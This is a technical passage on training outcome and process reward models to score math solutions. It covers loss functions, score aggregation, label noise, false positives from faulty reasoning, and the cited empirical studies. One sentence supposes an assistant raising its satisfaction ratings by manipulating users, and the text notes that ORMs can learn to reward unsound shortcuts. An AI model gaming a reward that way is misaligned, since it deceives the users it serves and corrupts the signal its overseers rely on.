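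A developer can also compute a single loss for the whole solution from the hidden state of its last token, usually a special end-of-text token. Lambert describes this as the usual design for preference models. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained an ORM with one prediction per solution for tasks in which a model calls tools such as a search engine or a calculator. They added a linear layer to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to output the probability that the whole sequence of tool calls is correct, and trained it with cross-entropy. This design is simple, but the layer isn't trained to make predictions partway through a solution.

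Lambert also describes a loss on the average logit, which he credits to a 2025 paper by Lyu and colleagues. The model produces a logit $w_t$ at every token, averages these logits, and applies the logistic function once:

$$\bar p=\sigma\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\right).$$

The cross-entropy loss then compares $\bar p$ with the outcome label. This looks like the per-token loss but trains the model differently. By the chain rule, the gradient for each logit is $(\bar p-r)/T$, the same at every token, whereas the per-token loss gives $(p_t-r)/T$. For a correct solution with three tokens and logits of −1, 0 and 4, the gradients are:

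| Logit | Per-token loss | Average-logit loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | −0.244 | −0.090 |
| 0 | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.090 |

The per-token loss mostly raises the logits that are too low and barely changes the one that already predicts success, while the average-logit loss raises all three equally.

The individual logits also can no longer be read as probabilities. If the model lowered every solution's first logit by 1 and raised its second by 1, the averages and the loss would stay the same. A developer can still read each logit as a contribution to a total, but a logit of 0 partway through a solution no longer means an even chance of success.

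### Turning the predictions into one score

A model that predicts at every token leaves a choice of how to get one number at the end. For the same three logits, the per-token probabilities are 0.269, 0.500 and 0.982. The table compares three readouts on this solution and on another whose logits are all 2:

| Readout | Logits −1, 0, 4 | Logits 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability at the last token | 0.982 | 0.881 |
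| Mean of the probabilities | 0.584 | 0.881 |
| Logistic function of the mean logit | 0.731 | 0.881 |

Best-of-N would choose the solution on the left with the last-token readout, and the one on the right with either average.

The method for scoring a solution should match the loss used in training. After per-token training, only the last prediction takes the whole solution into account. Each earlier prediction estimates how likely the generator was to succeed from that point. Averaging these in penalizes a solution whose outcome was hard to predict at the start. It can also hide a late mistake. If a model gives 0.98 at each of the first 99 tokens of a solution and 0.02 at the last, where the wrong answer appears, the mean is still 0.97.

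A model trained on the average logit must also be scored by the average logit, because its loss controls only that average. Late mistakes are hard to reflect in the score here too. If all 100 logits of a solution are 2, the last one alone would have to fall by 400 to bring the mean down to −2. The model would probably have to spread the change over many tokens, which is impossible if the mistake is in the last one.

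Averaging smooths out random errors in individual predictions. This benefit matters more for reasoning models, whose solutions can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

### Writing a critique before the verdict

All the designs so far compute a score from a hidden state as the model reads the solution. A generative outcome model writes a critique of the solution and then gives a verdict, such as Yes or No. For solution B, the model might write that step 2 counts one bag of rolls although the bakery sold three, and its verdict would be No.

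Both parts are ordinary text, so a developer can train them with the usual next-token loss. For a problem *x*, a solution *y*, a critique with tokens $c_1,\dots,c_M$ and a verdict *v*, the loss is

$$\ell=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \pi(c_j\mid x,y,c_{<j})-\log \pi(v\mid x,y,c),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a token. The outcome label supplies the correct verdict but not the critique. A developer can sample critiques from a capable model and keep those whose verdicts agree with the label. This lets in some bad critiques, because a critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, just as a generator can reach the right answer through faulty steps.

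The answer score is the probability of Yes after the critique, divided by the total probability of Yes and No. It depends on which critique the model happened to write. Once a critique has claimed to find an error, the model will usually give Yes a probability close to 0, even if the claim is false. A developer can reduce this dependence by sampling *K* critiques and averaging:

$$s=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c^{(k)}).$$

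If six of eight critiques lead to a probability of 0.98 and two lead to 0.02, the score is 0.74.

Writing a critique probably helps by giving the model extra computation. The model can redo 3 × 10 in writing and compare the result with the solution, whereas an ordinary ORM has to judge from a single reading. However, scoring takes more time and compute because the model writes each critique one token at a time. The verdict can also make up very little of the training loss. With a 200-token critique, it accounts for one of 201 terms unless the developer gives it more weight.

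Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to do worse than existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. This is only weak evidence about models trained on outcome labels, because he is discussing all generative reward models, including general-purpose language models prompted to compare two chat responses.

### Scorers that read the generator's hidden states

Some recent systems score a solution by feeding the generator's hidden states to a much smaller model. The generator has already computed these states for every token, so a second large model doesn't have to process the solution.

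*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a frozen 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator with a 0.6-billion-parameter scorer. It splits the generator's reasoning into steps at blank lines and passes the hidden state at the end of each step to the scorer. The training set had 133,000 solutions, half of them right, and every step got its solution's outcome label. The answer score is the mean of the step scores. Yu and colleagues call the scorer a process verifier, but it learns from one label per solution, as an ORM does.

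The scorer has three classes, "right", "wrong" and a buffer, to handle good steps in wrong solutions and bad steps in right ones. Their probabilities $p^r$, $p^w$ and $p^b$ sum to 1. The loss for a step is $-\log(p^r+p^b)$ in a right solution and $-\log(p^w+p^b)$ in a wrong one, so the scorer can put a doubtful step in the buffer without a penalty. As written, a scorer that put every step in the buffer would have zero loss and learn nothing. The results show that training did not end there, but the step score $p^r$ is no longer an estimate of value (the probability of success), though it can be useful for ranking.

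With 32 samples per problem, the scorer chose a correct solution on 137 of 260 competition problems, compared with 124 for majority voting. With 16 samples, the counts were 130 and 122. AceMath's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which scores whole solutions, was right on 110 with 32 samples. But it dates from 2024, before the Qwen3 generator, so it may have done worse more because the solutions differ from those it was trained on than because it lacks step scores.

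In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller scorer, a two-layer network. For each generator, they trained it on 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong solutions to past HMMT problems, again copying the outcome label to every step. Because wrong solutions tend to be longer and contribute more steps, the team gave extra weight to steps from right solutions. This weighting shifts the scores, as rebalancing does.

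The scorer works while the generator is still writing. The system starts 64 solutions at once, and whenever the processor's memory fills up, it drops the solution with the lowest average step score so far. The solutions that remain take part in a vote weighted by their average scores. The table shows the results on the 2024 and 2025 HMMT problems:

| Generator | Accuracy, majority voting | Accuracy, with scorer | Seconds per problem, majority voting | Seconds per problem, with scorer |
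|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 57.9% | 64.2% | 2,055 | 856 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3), 8 billion | 62.9% | 66.3% | 2,891 | 1,061 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 65.9% | 67.1% | 2,467 | 637 |

Predictions made before the end account for most of the time saved, because a scorer that works only on complete solutions cannot drop any early. Predictions averaged over the first quarter of the steps partly separated right solutions from wrong ones, and the gap widened as the solutions continued.

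The trained scorer accounts for less of the accuracy gain than it appears from the table. DeepConf, which drops solutions and weights votes by the generator's own confidence, needs no trained scorer and reached 62.5%, 64.2% and 66.3% with the same three generators. The scorer beat it by 0.8 to 2.1 points. On graduate-level science questions, which it was not trained on, the scorer beat majority voting by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

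A scorer that reads a generator's hidden states works only with that generator. Other generators represent the same text with different numbers, so each needs its own scorer, and developers can't build one for a model whose interface returns only text. An ORM that reads the text itself can score any generator's solutions, although its scores may be less reliable on solutions unlike its training data.

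## What does a model learn when only the final answer is labelled?

A solution with faulty reasoning can still get the label 1, as the bakery solution did when its two errors cancelled out. How much this matters depends on how often faulty reasoning ends in the right answer, and whether this happens more with some kinds of solution than others.

### How false positives change the score

Consider a group of solutions that an ORM can't tell apart. A fraction *s* of them are sound, and each unsound one reaches the right answer with probability *e*. If every sound solution gets the label 1, the fraction of the group with that label is

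$$q=s+e(1-s).$$

The ORM minimizes cross-entropy by giving the whole group a score of *q*, which overestimates soundness by *e*(1 − *s*).

A constant *e* does not change the ranking. Rearranging the formula gives $q=e+(1-e)s$, which increases with *s*. With *e* = 0.1, a group with no sound solutions gets 0.1 and an entirely sound group gets 1, so the scores keep their order but cover a narrower range.

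If *e* varies between groups, the order can reverse. Suppose some solutions to a problem derive the answer and others extrapolate it from a pattern in small cases:

| Group | Sound (*s*) | Unsound but right (*e*) | Best score (*q*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Derivations | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.608 |
| Extrapolated patterns | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Best-of-N would pick an extrapolated pattern, even though the derivations are more often sound. More training data wouldn't help, because 0.625 is the correct estimate of how often those solutions get the label 1. The extrapolated pattern is the better choice for someone who only needs the answer, but a mistake for someone who needs the reasoning, such as a student or an engineer who will reuse the method.

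The format of the question strongly affects *e*. A blind guess is right 25% of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options and 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question, but only 0.1% of the time on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics reasoning, kept only questions with exact-match answers for this reason. If guessing raises *e* equally for all solutions to one problem, best-of-N still ranks them correctly. But the ORM's scores then aren't comparable across problems, which matters for a system that declines to answer when the score is below a threshold.

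A label of 1 is less reliable on harder problems. With *e* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.5, 20% of the solutions labelled 1 are unsound. If *s* falls to 0.1, the share rises to 69%, because there are fewer sound solutions and more unsound ones that reach the right answer by luck.

Some reasoning errors barely affect the final answer. Uesato and colleagues show a solution to a problem about a classroom with 30 boys, three times as many girls, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. The generator divided 30 by 10 and repeatedly called the result "3 boys", but then added 90 girls, 30 boys and 3 nongendered children to get the correct total of 123.

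### When the checker rejects a correct answer

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. If the checker rejects a sound solution with probability *d*, the best score becomes

$$q=s(1-d)+e(1-s)=e+(1-d-e)s.$$

With constant error rates, the ranking stays the same as long as *d* + *e* is below 1, so a checker that sometimes fails to match 0.5 with 1/2 does limited damage. A wrong reference answer does more, because every sound solution to that problem is labelled 0 and only solutions that reach the same wrong answer are labelled 1. In that case *d* = 1 and *q* = *e*(1 − *s*), which falls as *s* rises.

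Wrong reference answers are common in some recent collections of difficult questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written problems, and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires solvers to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and the checker marks answers based on it wrong.

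*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts audit six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. In many cases the model's solution was correct and the reference was not. The paper warns that optimizing for scores on such benchmarks could penalize correct reasoning. These benchmarks are test sets, and a training set of easier problems can have far fewer errors. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain errors that break them.

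### How often right answers come from unsound solutions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions with correct final answers step by step for arithmetic errors, misused theorems, misunderstood concepts and missing steps, ignoring slips that didn't matter. They found false positives, meaning correct answers with flawed reasoning, in every model and dataset, and more of them on harder problems. On the AIME, general-purpose Llama models had much higher rates than Qwen models trained for mathematics. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than a 70-billion-parameter Llama, mainly because the Llama more often skipped steps or relied on unjustified assumptions. The study didn't include long-reasoning models like those now in use.

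For newer models, the figures depend heavily on what counts as a fault:

- Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, tested 14 models on 150 problems. Of the 996 solutions with right answers, 66, or 6.6%, scored 3 or less out of 10 for their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro judged the steps, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with human ones. The scoring rule also deducts points for solutions much longer or shorter than the reference, so a low score doesn't always mean a faulty argument.
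- *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to look for defects in solutions to the 2026 AIME by Nemotron 3 Super, a model that got 80% of the answers right. The panel found an average of 0.17 fatal defects per right-answer solution and 2.31 per wrong-answer solution.
- *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without showing them an automatic auditor's verdicts. The experts judged that 35.2% used a shortcut, with 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics. A shortcut may contain no false step, so this is a broader category than an error in the reasoning.

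Two of these results allow a rough estimate of *e*. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 1,104 solutions had wrong answers. If all of these were unsound, along with the 66 low-scoring solutions that had right answers, *e* is 66/1,170, or about 6%. In *Reasoning Jury*, 20 of every 100 solutions had wrong answers. If each fatal defect was in a different solution, another 13.6 had right answers but were unsound, so *e* is 13.6/33.6, or about 40%. This is an upper limit, because some solutions probably had several defects.

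The two figures are based on different problems, judges and definitions, so they don't establish a trend. But *e* could well rise as generators improve. A better generator makes fewer mistakes that lead to a wrong answer, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes may not affect the answer.

### An ORM that agreed with the step labels

An ideal ORM would give every right answer a score of 1, even if the steps were faulty, but the one Uesato and colleagues trained in 2022 didn't.

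Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first step with a major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The ORM was trained only on outcome labels. They then compared its predictions with both kinds of label on 913 steps from 162 held-out solutions. The predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time.

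Part of this gap comes from correct steps in solutions that fail later. If an ORM predicts a 70% chance of success after the first step of solution B, its prediction matches the step label but not the outcome label. This is true even if the ORM has learned only how often solutions that start this way succeed.

The last step gives a fairer test, because the ORM has then read the whole solution. At that point, the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the right answer despite a faulty step. The ORM still agreed more with the step labels, so it gave low scores to some of these solutions. However, this result depends on how many of the 162 solutions were of this kind.

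Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing correct steps was easier for the ORM than working out the final answer internally. This fits the formula. If an ORM can detect a faulty step but can't check the answer, it can't distinguish between solutions with that fault, so the best score for all of them is *e*, the share labelled 1. When *e* is low, an unsound solution gets a low score even if its own label was 1.

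A further experiment supports this explanation. Annotators checked the reasoning in 200 right-answer solutions from each system and recorded how many had at least one faulty step:

| Generator | Chosen by majority vote | Chosen with the ORM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned on human-written solutions | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Trained on its own right-answer solutions | 19.8% | 12.4% |

All of these solutions had the right answer, so an ORM that checked only the answer could not have reduced the error rate by choosing among them. The improvement was proportionally smaller with the second generator, whose right answers more often came with faulty steps. A higher *e* would have this effect, since penalizing faults would improve the ORM's predictions less. But the estimates are noisy. The 4.4% would be 0.6% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 8.3% if only one did, and the 12.4% would be 2.1% or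 22.8%.

Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result. They say it may depend on how hard it is for the model to compute the answer without writing out its reasoning, and on the fact that wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

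The first condition may also fail as models improve. A model that can solve a grade-school problem without writing out steps can predict the label by comparing its own answer with the solution's final answer, ignoring the solution's reasoning. An ORM built from that model could be more accurate on final answers but worse at rejecting unsound solutions.

### Why a negative label on a long solution reveals little

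A wrong final answer shows that something went wrong but not where. Lightman and colleagues call finding the responsible step credit assignment, and say it is particularly difficult on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error.

Suppose each step of a solution has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that any wrong step ruins the answer. A solution with *n* steps is then wrong with probability $1-0.9^n$, and once we learn that it is wrong, the chance that any particular step is at fault becomes

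$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.9^{\,n}}.$$

| Steps | Chance of a wrong answer | Chance a given step is wrong, after a label of 0 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 19% | 53% |
| 5 | 41% | 24% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

With two steps, a label of 0 raises the probability that each step is wrong from 10% to 53%. With 20 steps, it barely changes that probability, because we already expected the solution to fail. A label of 1 would be much more informative, since it would show that all 20 steps are correct, but only 12% of 20-step solutions get one. A label marking the first error would identify the faulty step and show that every step before it is correct.

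An ORM can still learn about individual steps by comparing many solutions, but only if some of them are right. If the generator solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 samples contain one right solution on average, and 37% of such sets contain no right solution. When there is none, the ORM has to rely on similar mistakes in other problems.

### Replacing the answer check with a judge of the steps

Lightman and colleagues tested how much the quality of the outcome label matters. Human labels were too expensive, so they used their large GPT-4-based PRM to label data for small reward models. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled the same solutions in several ways. They trained one ORM on the usual final-answer check and another on outcome labels from the large PRM, which marked a solution as correct only if it gave no step more than a 20% probability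 of being wrong.

The ORM trained on the PRM's outcome labels was noticeably better at best-of-N than the ORM trained on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to false positives, because the PRM can reject solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, while the answer check can't. Small models trained on the PRM's step labels did better still.

It is surprising that the PRM's labels produced the better ORM, because the test measured success by final answers. Checking the final answer gives the same label as the test, apart from grading errors, while the PRM can approve a wrong answer if the steps look convincing. The PRM's labels probably worked better because they were more consistent. A small model can learn to recognize a kind of mistake from fewer examples if solutions containing it are always labelled 0 than if they are labelled 1 whenever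 the answer happens to be right.

Another possible explanation is that the large PRM's labels are easier for the small models to predict than whether an answer is right, because the labels come from a language model of similar design. The experiment can't separate this effect from the removal of false positives. Lightman and colleagues also note that false positives may be unusually common in MATH, the competition dataset they used, and they leave open which of the two ORMs is the fairer example of outcome training.

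### Why more samples can lower accuracy

The 2021 verifier became less accurate beyond about 400 samples per problem, and Lightman and colleagues saw a milder form of this with their ORM in 2023. They divided the test problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. As the number of samples grew, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly on the easiest group and rose most on the hardest.

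It may seem odd that the easiest problems suffered, but a simple model shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the chance that a sample is right and *w* the chance that it is a wrong solution that the ORM scores above every right one. Suppose the ORM ranks all other wrong solutions below the right ones. Best-of-N then succeeds if the pool contains at least one right solution and none of the misleading ones, which has probability

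$$(1-w)^N-(1-w-p)^N.$$

With *w* = 0.001, the accuracy is:

| Samples | Easy problem, *p* = 0.5 | Hard problem, *p* = 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 57.4% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 36.8% |

On the easy problem, ten samples almost always include a right solution, and after that more samples only add chances to draw a misleading one. On the hard problem, the growing chance of finding a right solution outweighs this risk until about 240 samples. Real declines are much gentler than in the table, presumably because many problems have no wrong solutions that the ORM scores so highly.

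If a faulty shortcut often gives the right answer on the training problems, those solutions get false-positive labels and the ORM learns to score the shortcut highly. The ORM will do this even on a new problem where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Accuracy doesn't always decline as the number of samples grows within the range developers commonly use. *AgentV-RL* (2026) tested scorers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 32, 64 and 128 samples. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, without special training, accuracy was 53.0%, 50.4% and 51.0%. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained by rewarding correct verdicts reached 73.8%, 76.2% and 79.0%. Neither is an ordinary ORM, and 128 samples is well short of the 400 at which the 2021 verifier peaked.

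Sampling more solutions also doesn't stop a reward model from choosing unsound ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model to choose among up to 256 solutions. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, both when a program checked only the final answers and when people also checked the reasoning, but the gap between the two measures remained.

The usual upper limit for best-of-N, the chance that at least one sample has the right answer, is even more misleading because it counts lucky guesses. Twenty blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99.7% of the time. On the AIME, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that this limit was far above best-of-N accuracy when a program checked the samples, and that the gap shrank when people excluded unsound solutions. Some of the gap that a better ORM might appear able to close is therefore due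 to lucky answers.

### Solutions from an unfamiliar generator

Both *s* and *e* describe solutions from a particular generator, so an ORM's scores can be wrong for solutions from another one. For example, if the training generator writes short solutions when it is guessing, the ORM can lower its loss by giving short solutions low scores. It would then misjudge a confident three-page solution based on a guess, or a correct four-line proof, from a different generator.

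The evidence on how much changing the generator matters is mixed. Uesato and colleagues kept the same ORM while they repeatedly retrained their fine-tuned generator on its highest-scoring solutions. In preliminary experiments, updating the ORM after each round made no significant difference, but the retrained generator was still closely related to the original. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that a reward model built for Qwen's mathematics models also improved the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the AIME. They didn't compare it with a reward model trained on Llama's own solutions, so the effect of changing generators is unknown.

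*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) found a much larger failure when it tested models that judge translations of ordinary sentences into formal logic. The ORM had an AUC of 0.762 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.509 to 0.577 on six datasets in other logical styles, which is little better than guessing. A verifier that generates text to reach its verdict scored 0.642 to 0.964 on the same six datasets, so the translations could be judged.

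This test changed the logical notation as well as the source of the answers. Its incorrect translations were made by altering correct ones, so they may not resemble the mistakes a language model makes naturally. The test shows that an ORM can lose nearly all its ability to rank answers when the data changes, but changing only the generator, on familiar problems, may do much less harm.

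## How are step scores combined into one score for the answer?

To rank solutions by a PRM's step scores, a developer has to choose a rule for combining them, such as taking the product or the minimum. The right rule depends on what the step scores estimate, which depends on the labels in the PRM's training data.

### What a step score can mean

A typical PRM reads the whole solution once and makes a prediction at the end of each step, based on the text up to that point. Let $y_i$ be the label of step *i* and $p_i$ its score. Training minimizes the per-step cross-entropy

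$$\ell=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where *m* is the number of labelled steps. As with an ORM, the ideal score is the probability that the label is 1, given the text so far. Developers use labels with three different meanings, so a step score can be any of these:

- a conditional score, the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps are;
- a prefix score, the probability that every step so far is correct;
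- a value, the probability that the generator, continuing from this point, reaches the right final answer.

Papers usually call all three a step score or a process reward, so they are easy to mix up. The table shows ideal scores for two wrong ways of solving the bakery problem: solution B and the solution whose two errors cancel out. The values are invented.

| Step | Conditional score | Prefix score | Value |
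|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solution B: 4 × 12 = 48 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Solution B: 10 rolls sold | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Solution B: 48 − 10 = 38 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Cancelling errors: 4 × 12 = 46 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Cancelling errors: 3 × 10 = 28 | undefined | 0 | 0.96 |
| Cancelling errors: 46 − 28 = 18 | undefined | 0 | 1 |

A conditional score has no meaning after the first error because its condition is then false. A value can still rise again, as it does here when the second error cancels the first.

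### Labels from people

A PRM trained on PRM800K, the 800,000 human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected and released, gives conditional scores, meaning that each step's score assumes the earlier steps are correct. Labelers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the right final answer but had no reference solution. In the phase that supplied about 95% of the labels, the task ended at the first negative step, so the PRM never learns how to score steps after an error.

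When a PRM uses three labels, a developer has to decide how to count neutral. Suppose the PRM gives a routine step a probability of 0.30 for positive, 0.65 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. The step's score is 0.95 if neutral counts as correct and 0.30 if it doesn't. Multiplying the scores of four such steps gives 0.81 in the first case and 0.008 in the second. Lightman and colleagues count neutral as correct. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) does the same, and reports that this consistently worked better than using the positive probability alone.

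A language model can also supply the labels. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model find the earliest wrong step in solutions to questions on subjects from law to biology, and discarded every step after it. When they checked a small sample by hand, they agreed with the labels on 83% of the solutions marked fully correct and 70% of those marked as containing an error. Agreement on the correct solutions fell to 7% when the model's instructions left out the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps.

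Uesato and colleagues instead kept the steps after the first major mistake and labelled them all incorrect, which leads to prefix scores. They defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Their training set was small, with 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

Prefix and conditional scores can differ even before an error if the model is unsure about a step. Suppose the model gives step 3 a 70% chance of being correct and finds no error in step 4. The conditional score of step 4 is close to 1, because it assumes step 3 is correct. The prefix score stays near 0.70, because it still includes the chance that step 3 is wrong.

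### Labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, estimated values from final answers. At the end of each step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution several times, and a program checks each final answer. With *N* completions, of which *k* are right, the step gets one of two rollout labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{k}{N},\qquad y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }k\ge 1\\0&\text{if }k=0.\end{cases}$$

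Wang, Li and colleagues used *N* = 8, with a 7-billion-parameter Llemma model as the completer, and labelled about 440,000 solutions. They trained on the hard labels because an ordinary language-model training program can handle them unchanged, with two special tokens representing the two labels.

Soft and hard labels train a PRM to estimate different quantities. If the completer succeeds with probability *v*, the soft label is *v* on average, while the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-v)^8$, which is 0.57 when *v* = 0.1 and 0.94 when *v* = 0.3. A PRM trained on hard labels thus estimates whether the completer can still reach the right answer, not how likely it is to do so. Soft labels estimate *v* itself but are noisy, with a standard error of 0.18 for eight completions at *v* = 0.5. In both cases, *v* describes the completer, which may be stronger or weaker than the generator whose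 solutions the PRM will score.

Researchers sometimes use hard labels as a substitute for correctness labels, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) do in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They discard all steps after the first one labelled 0, which makes the scores resemble conditional ones. Results got worse as they required more of the eight completions to succeed for a step to be labelled 1. Hard and soft labels worked about equally well on raw data, but hard labels did much better than soft labels once the team kept only solutions where the rollouts and a judge model agreed on the first error. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step makes it harder to distinguish from an incorrect one.

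Even hard labels are an unreliable guide to correctness. On a difficult problem, a correct step might have a value of 0.05, and then all eight completions fail 66% of the time. A wrong step gets the label 1 if the completer ever notices and repairs it. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with ProcessBench, a test in which a model has to find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and on solutions without:

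| Training labels | Solutions | Finding the first error | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels worked best for finding errors, and the rollout labels worked best for choosing right answers, as we would expect if training on rollout labels makes a PRM predict whether the answer will be right. However, the best-of-8 differences are small, and PRM800K covers only one source of problems.

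### The rules on one example

Take two solutions to the same problem. The long one has ten steps, all with a score of 0.95. The short one has four, with scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99. For *n* steps, the common rules give:

| Rule | Formula | Long solution | Short solution | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Product | $\prod p_i$ | 0.599 | 0.679 | Short |
| Last | $p_n$ | 0.95 | 0.99 | Short |
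| Minimum | $\min p_i$ | 0.95 | 0.70 | Long |
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum p_i$ | 0.95 | 0.918 | Long |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod p_i\right)^{1/n}$ | 0.95 | 0.908 | Long |
| Sum of logits | $\sum\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ | 29.4 | 14.6 | Long |
| Mean logit | $\frac1n\sum\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ | 2.94 | 3.66 | Short |

Small doubts accumulate in the product. Each step of the long solution lowers the log of the product by −log 0.95 = 0.051, so ten steps lower it by 0.51. In the short solution, the doubtful step lowers it by 0.36 and the other three lower it by a combined 0.03, for a total of 0.39. The minimum uses only the score of the doubtful step.

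The mean, geometric mean and minimum differ in how much good steps can make up for a bad one. Suppose a solution has 19 steps at 0.99 and one obvious error at 0.01. Its mean is 0.941, which beats a solution with every step at 0.93. Its geometric mean is 0.787 and its minimum is 0.01, so it loses under either of those rules. But the geometric mean also dilutes an error if the solution is long enough. With 99 good steps and the same error, the geometric mean is 0.946, which beats 0.93.

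Logits let high scores compensate for low ones even more, because they have no upper limit. A step scored 0.9999 has a logit of 9.2 and a step scored 0.01 has a logit of −4.6, so one overconfident score can outweigh a clear error. Bayes' rule would justify summing the logits if each step score were independent evidence about one question, such as whether the final answer is right, and if right and wrong were equally likely beforehand. The sum doesn't estimate the probability that every step is correct.

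Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, chose the geometric mean for problems with images. Their system compares what a solution claims about the picture with facts that another model extracts from the picture. When the two disagree, the system pulls the scores of image-dependent steps towards 0.5, whatever the PRM gave them. They wanted a rule that responds to the size of these changes, and counting the steps above 0.5 would mostly miss them. However, 0.5 is neutral only on the logit scale, where it is 0. In a product, a step score of 0.5 halves the result, and in a geometric mean it strongly penalises a step that would otherwise have scored 0.95.

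Wang, Guan and colleagues also define four alternatives: the share of steps judged correct, a score that rewards unbroken runs of correct steps, an average that gives later steps more weight, and the position of the first error divided by the number of steps. Under the position rule as they define it, a solution whose only error is in the final step scores 1, the same as a solution with no errors.

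### Matching the rule to the score

For conditional scores, the product is the right rule. Let $C_i$ be the event that step *i* is correct. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(C_1,\dots,C_n)=P(C_1)\,P(C_2\mid C_1)\cdots P(C_n\mid C_1,\dots,C_{n-1}),$$

and each factor is a conditional score. The formula doesn't assume that errors are independent. Suppose step 1 is correct with probability 0.9 and step 2 only restates it. The conditional score of step 2 is 1, so the product stays at 0.9, which is correct.

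Training on labels up to the first error also fits the product. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the probability that the first error is at step *j* as

$$P(\text{first error at } j)=(1-p_j)\prod_{i<j}p_i.$$

The negative logarithm of the probability that the first error is at step *j* is the per-step cross-entropy for a solution with labels of 1 up to step *j* − 1 and a label of 0 at step *j*. For a solution with no errors, the loss is the negative logarithm of the product of all its scores. Minimizing the per-step loss is therefore the same as fitting the position of the first error by maximum likelihood. Solution B's scores of 0.98, 0.07 and 0.10 give a probability of 0.020 that the first error is at step 1, 0.911 that it is at step 2, and 0.062 that it is at step 3. The remaining 0.007 is the probability that there is no error, which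 equals the product of the three scores.

The chain rule strictly requires every factor to use the same information, but a PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step. If step 5 exposes a mistake in step 2 by contradicting it, the score of step 2 can't change, because it was computed without step 5. The product is exact for scores computed this way, but rescoring the steps with the full answer as input might give a different result.

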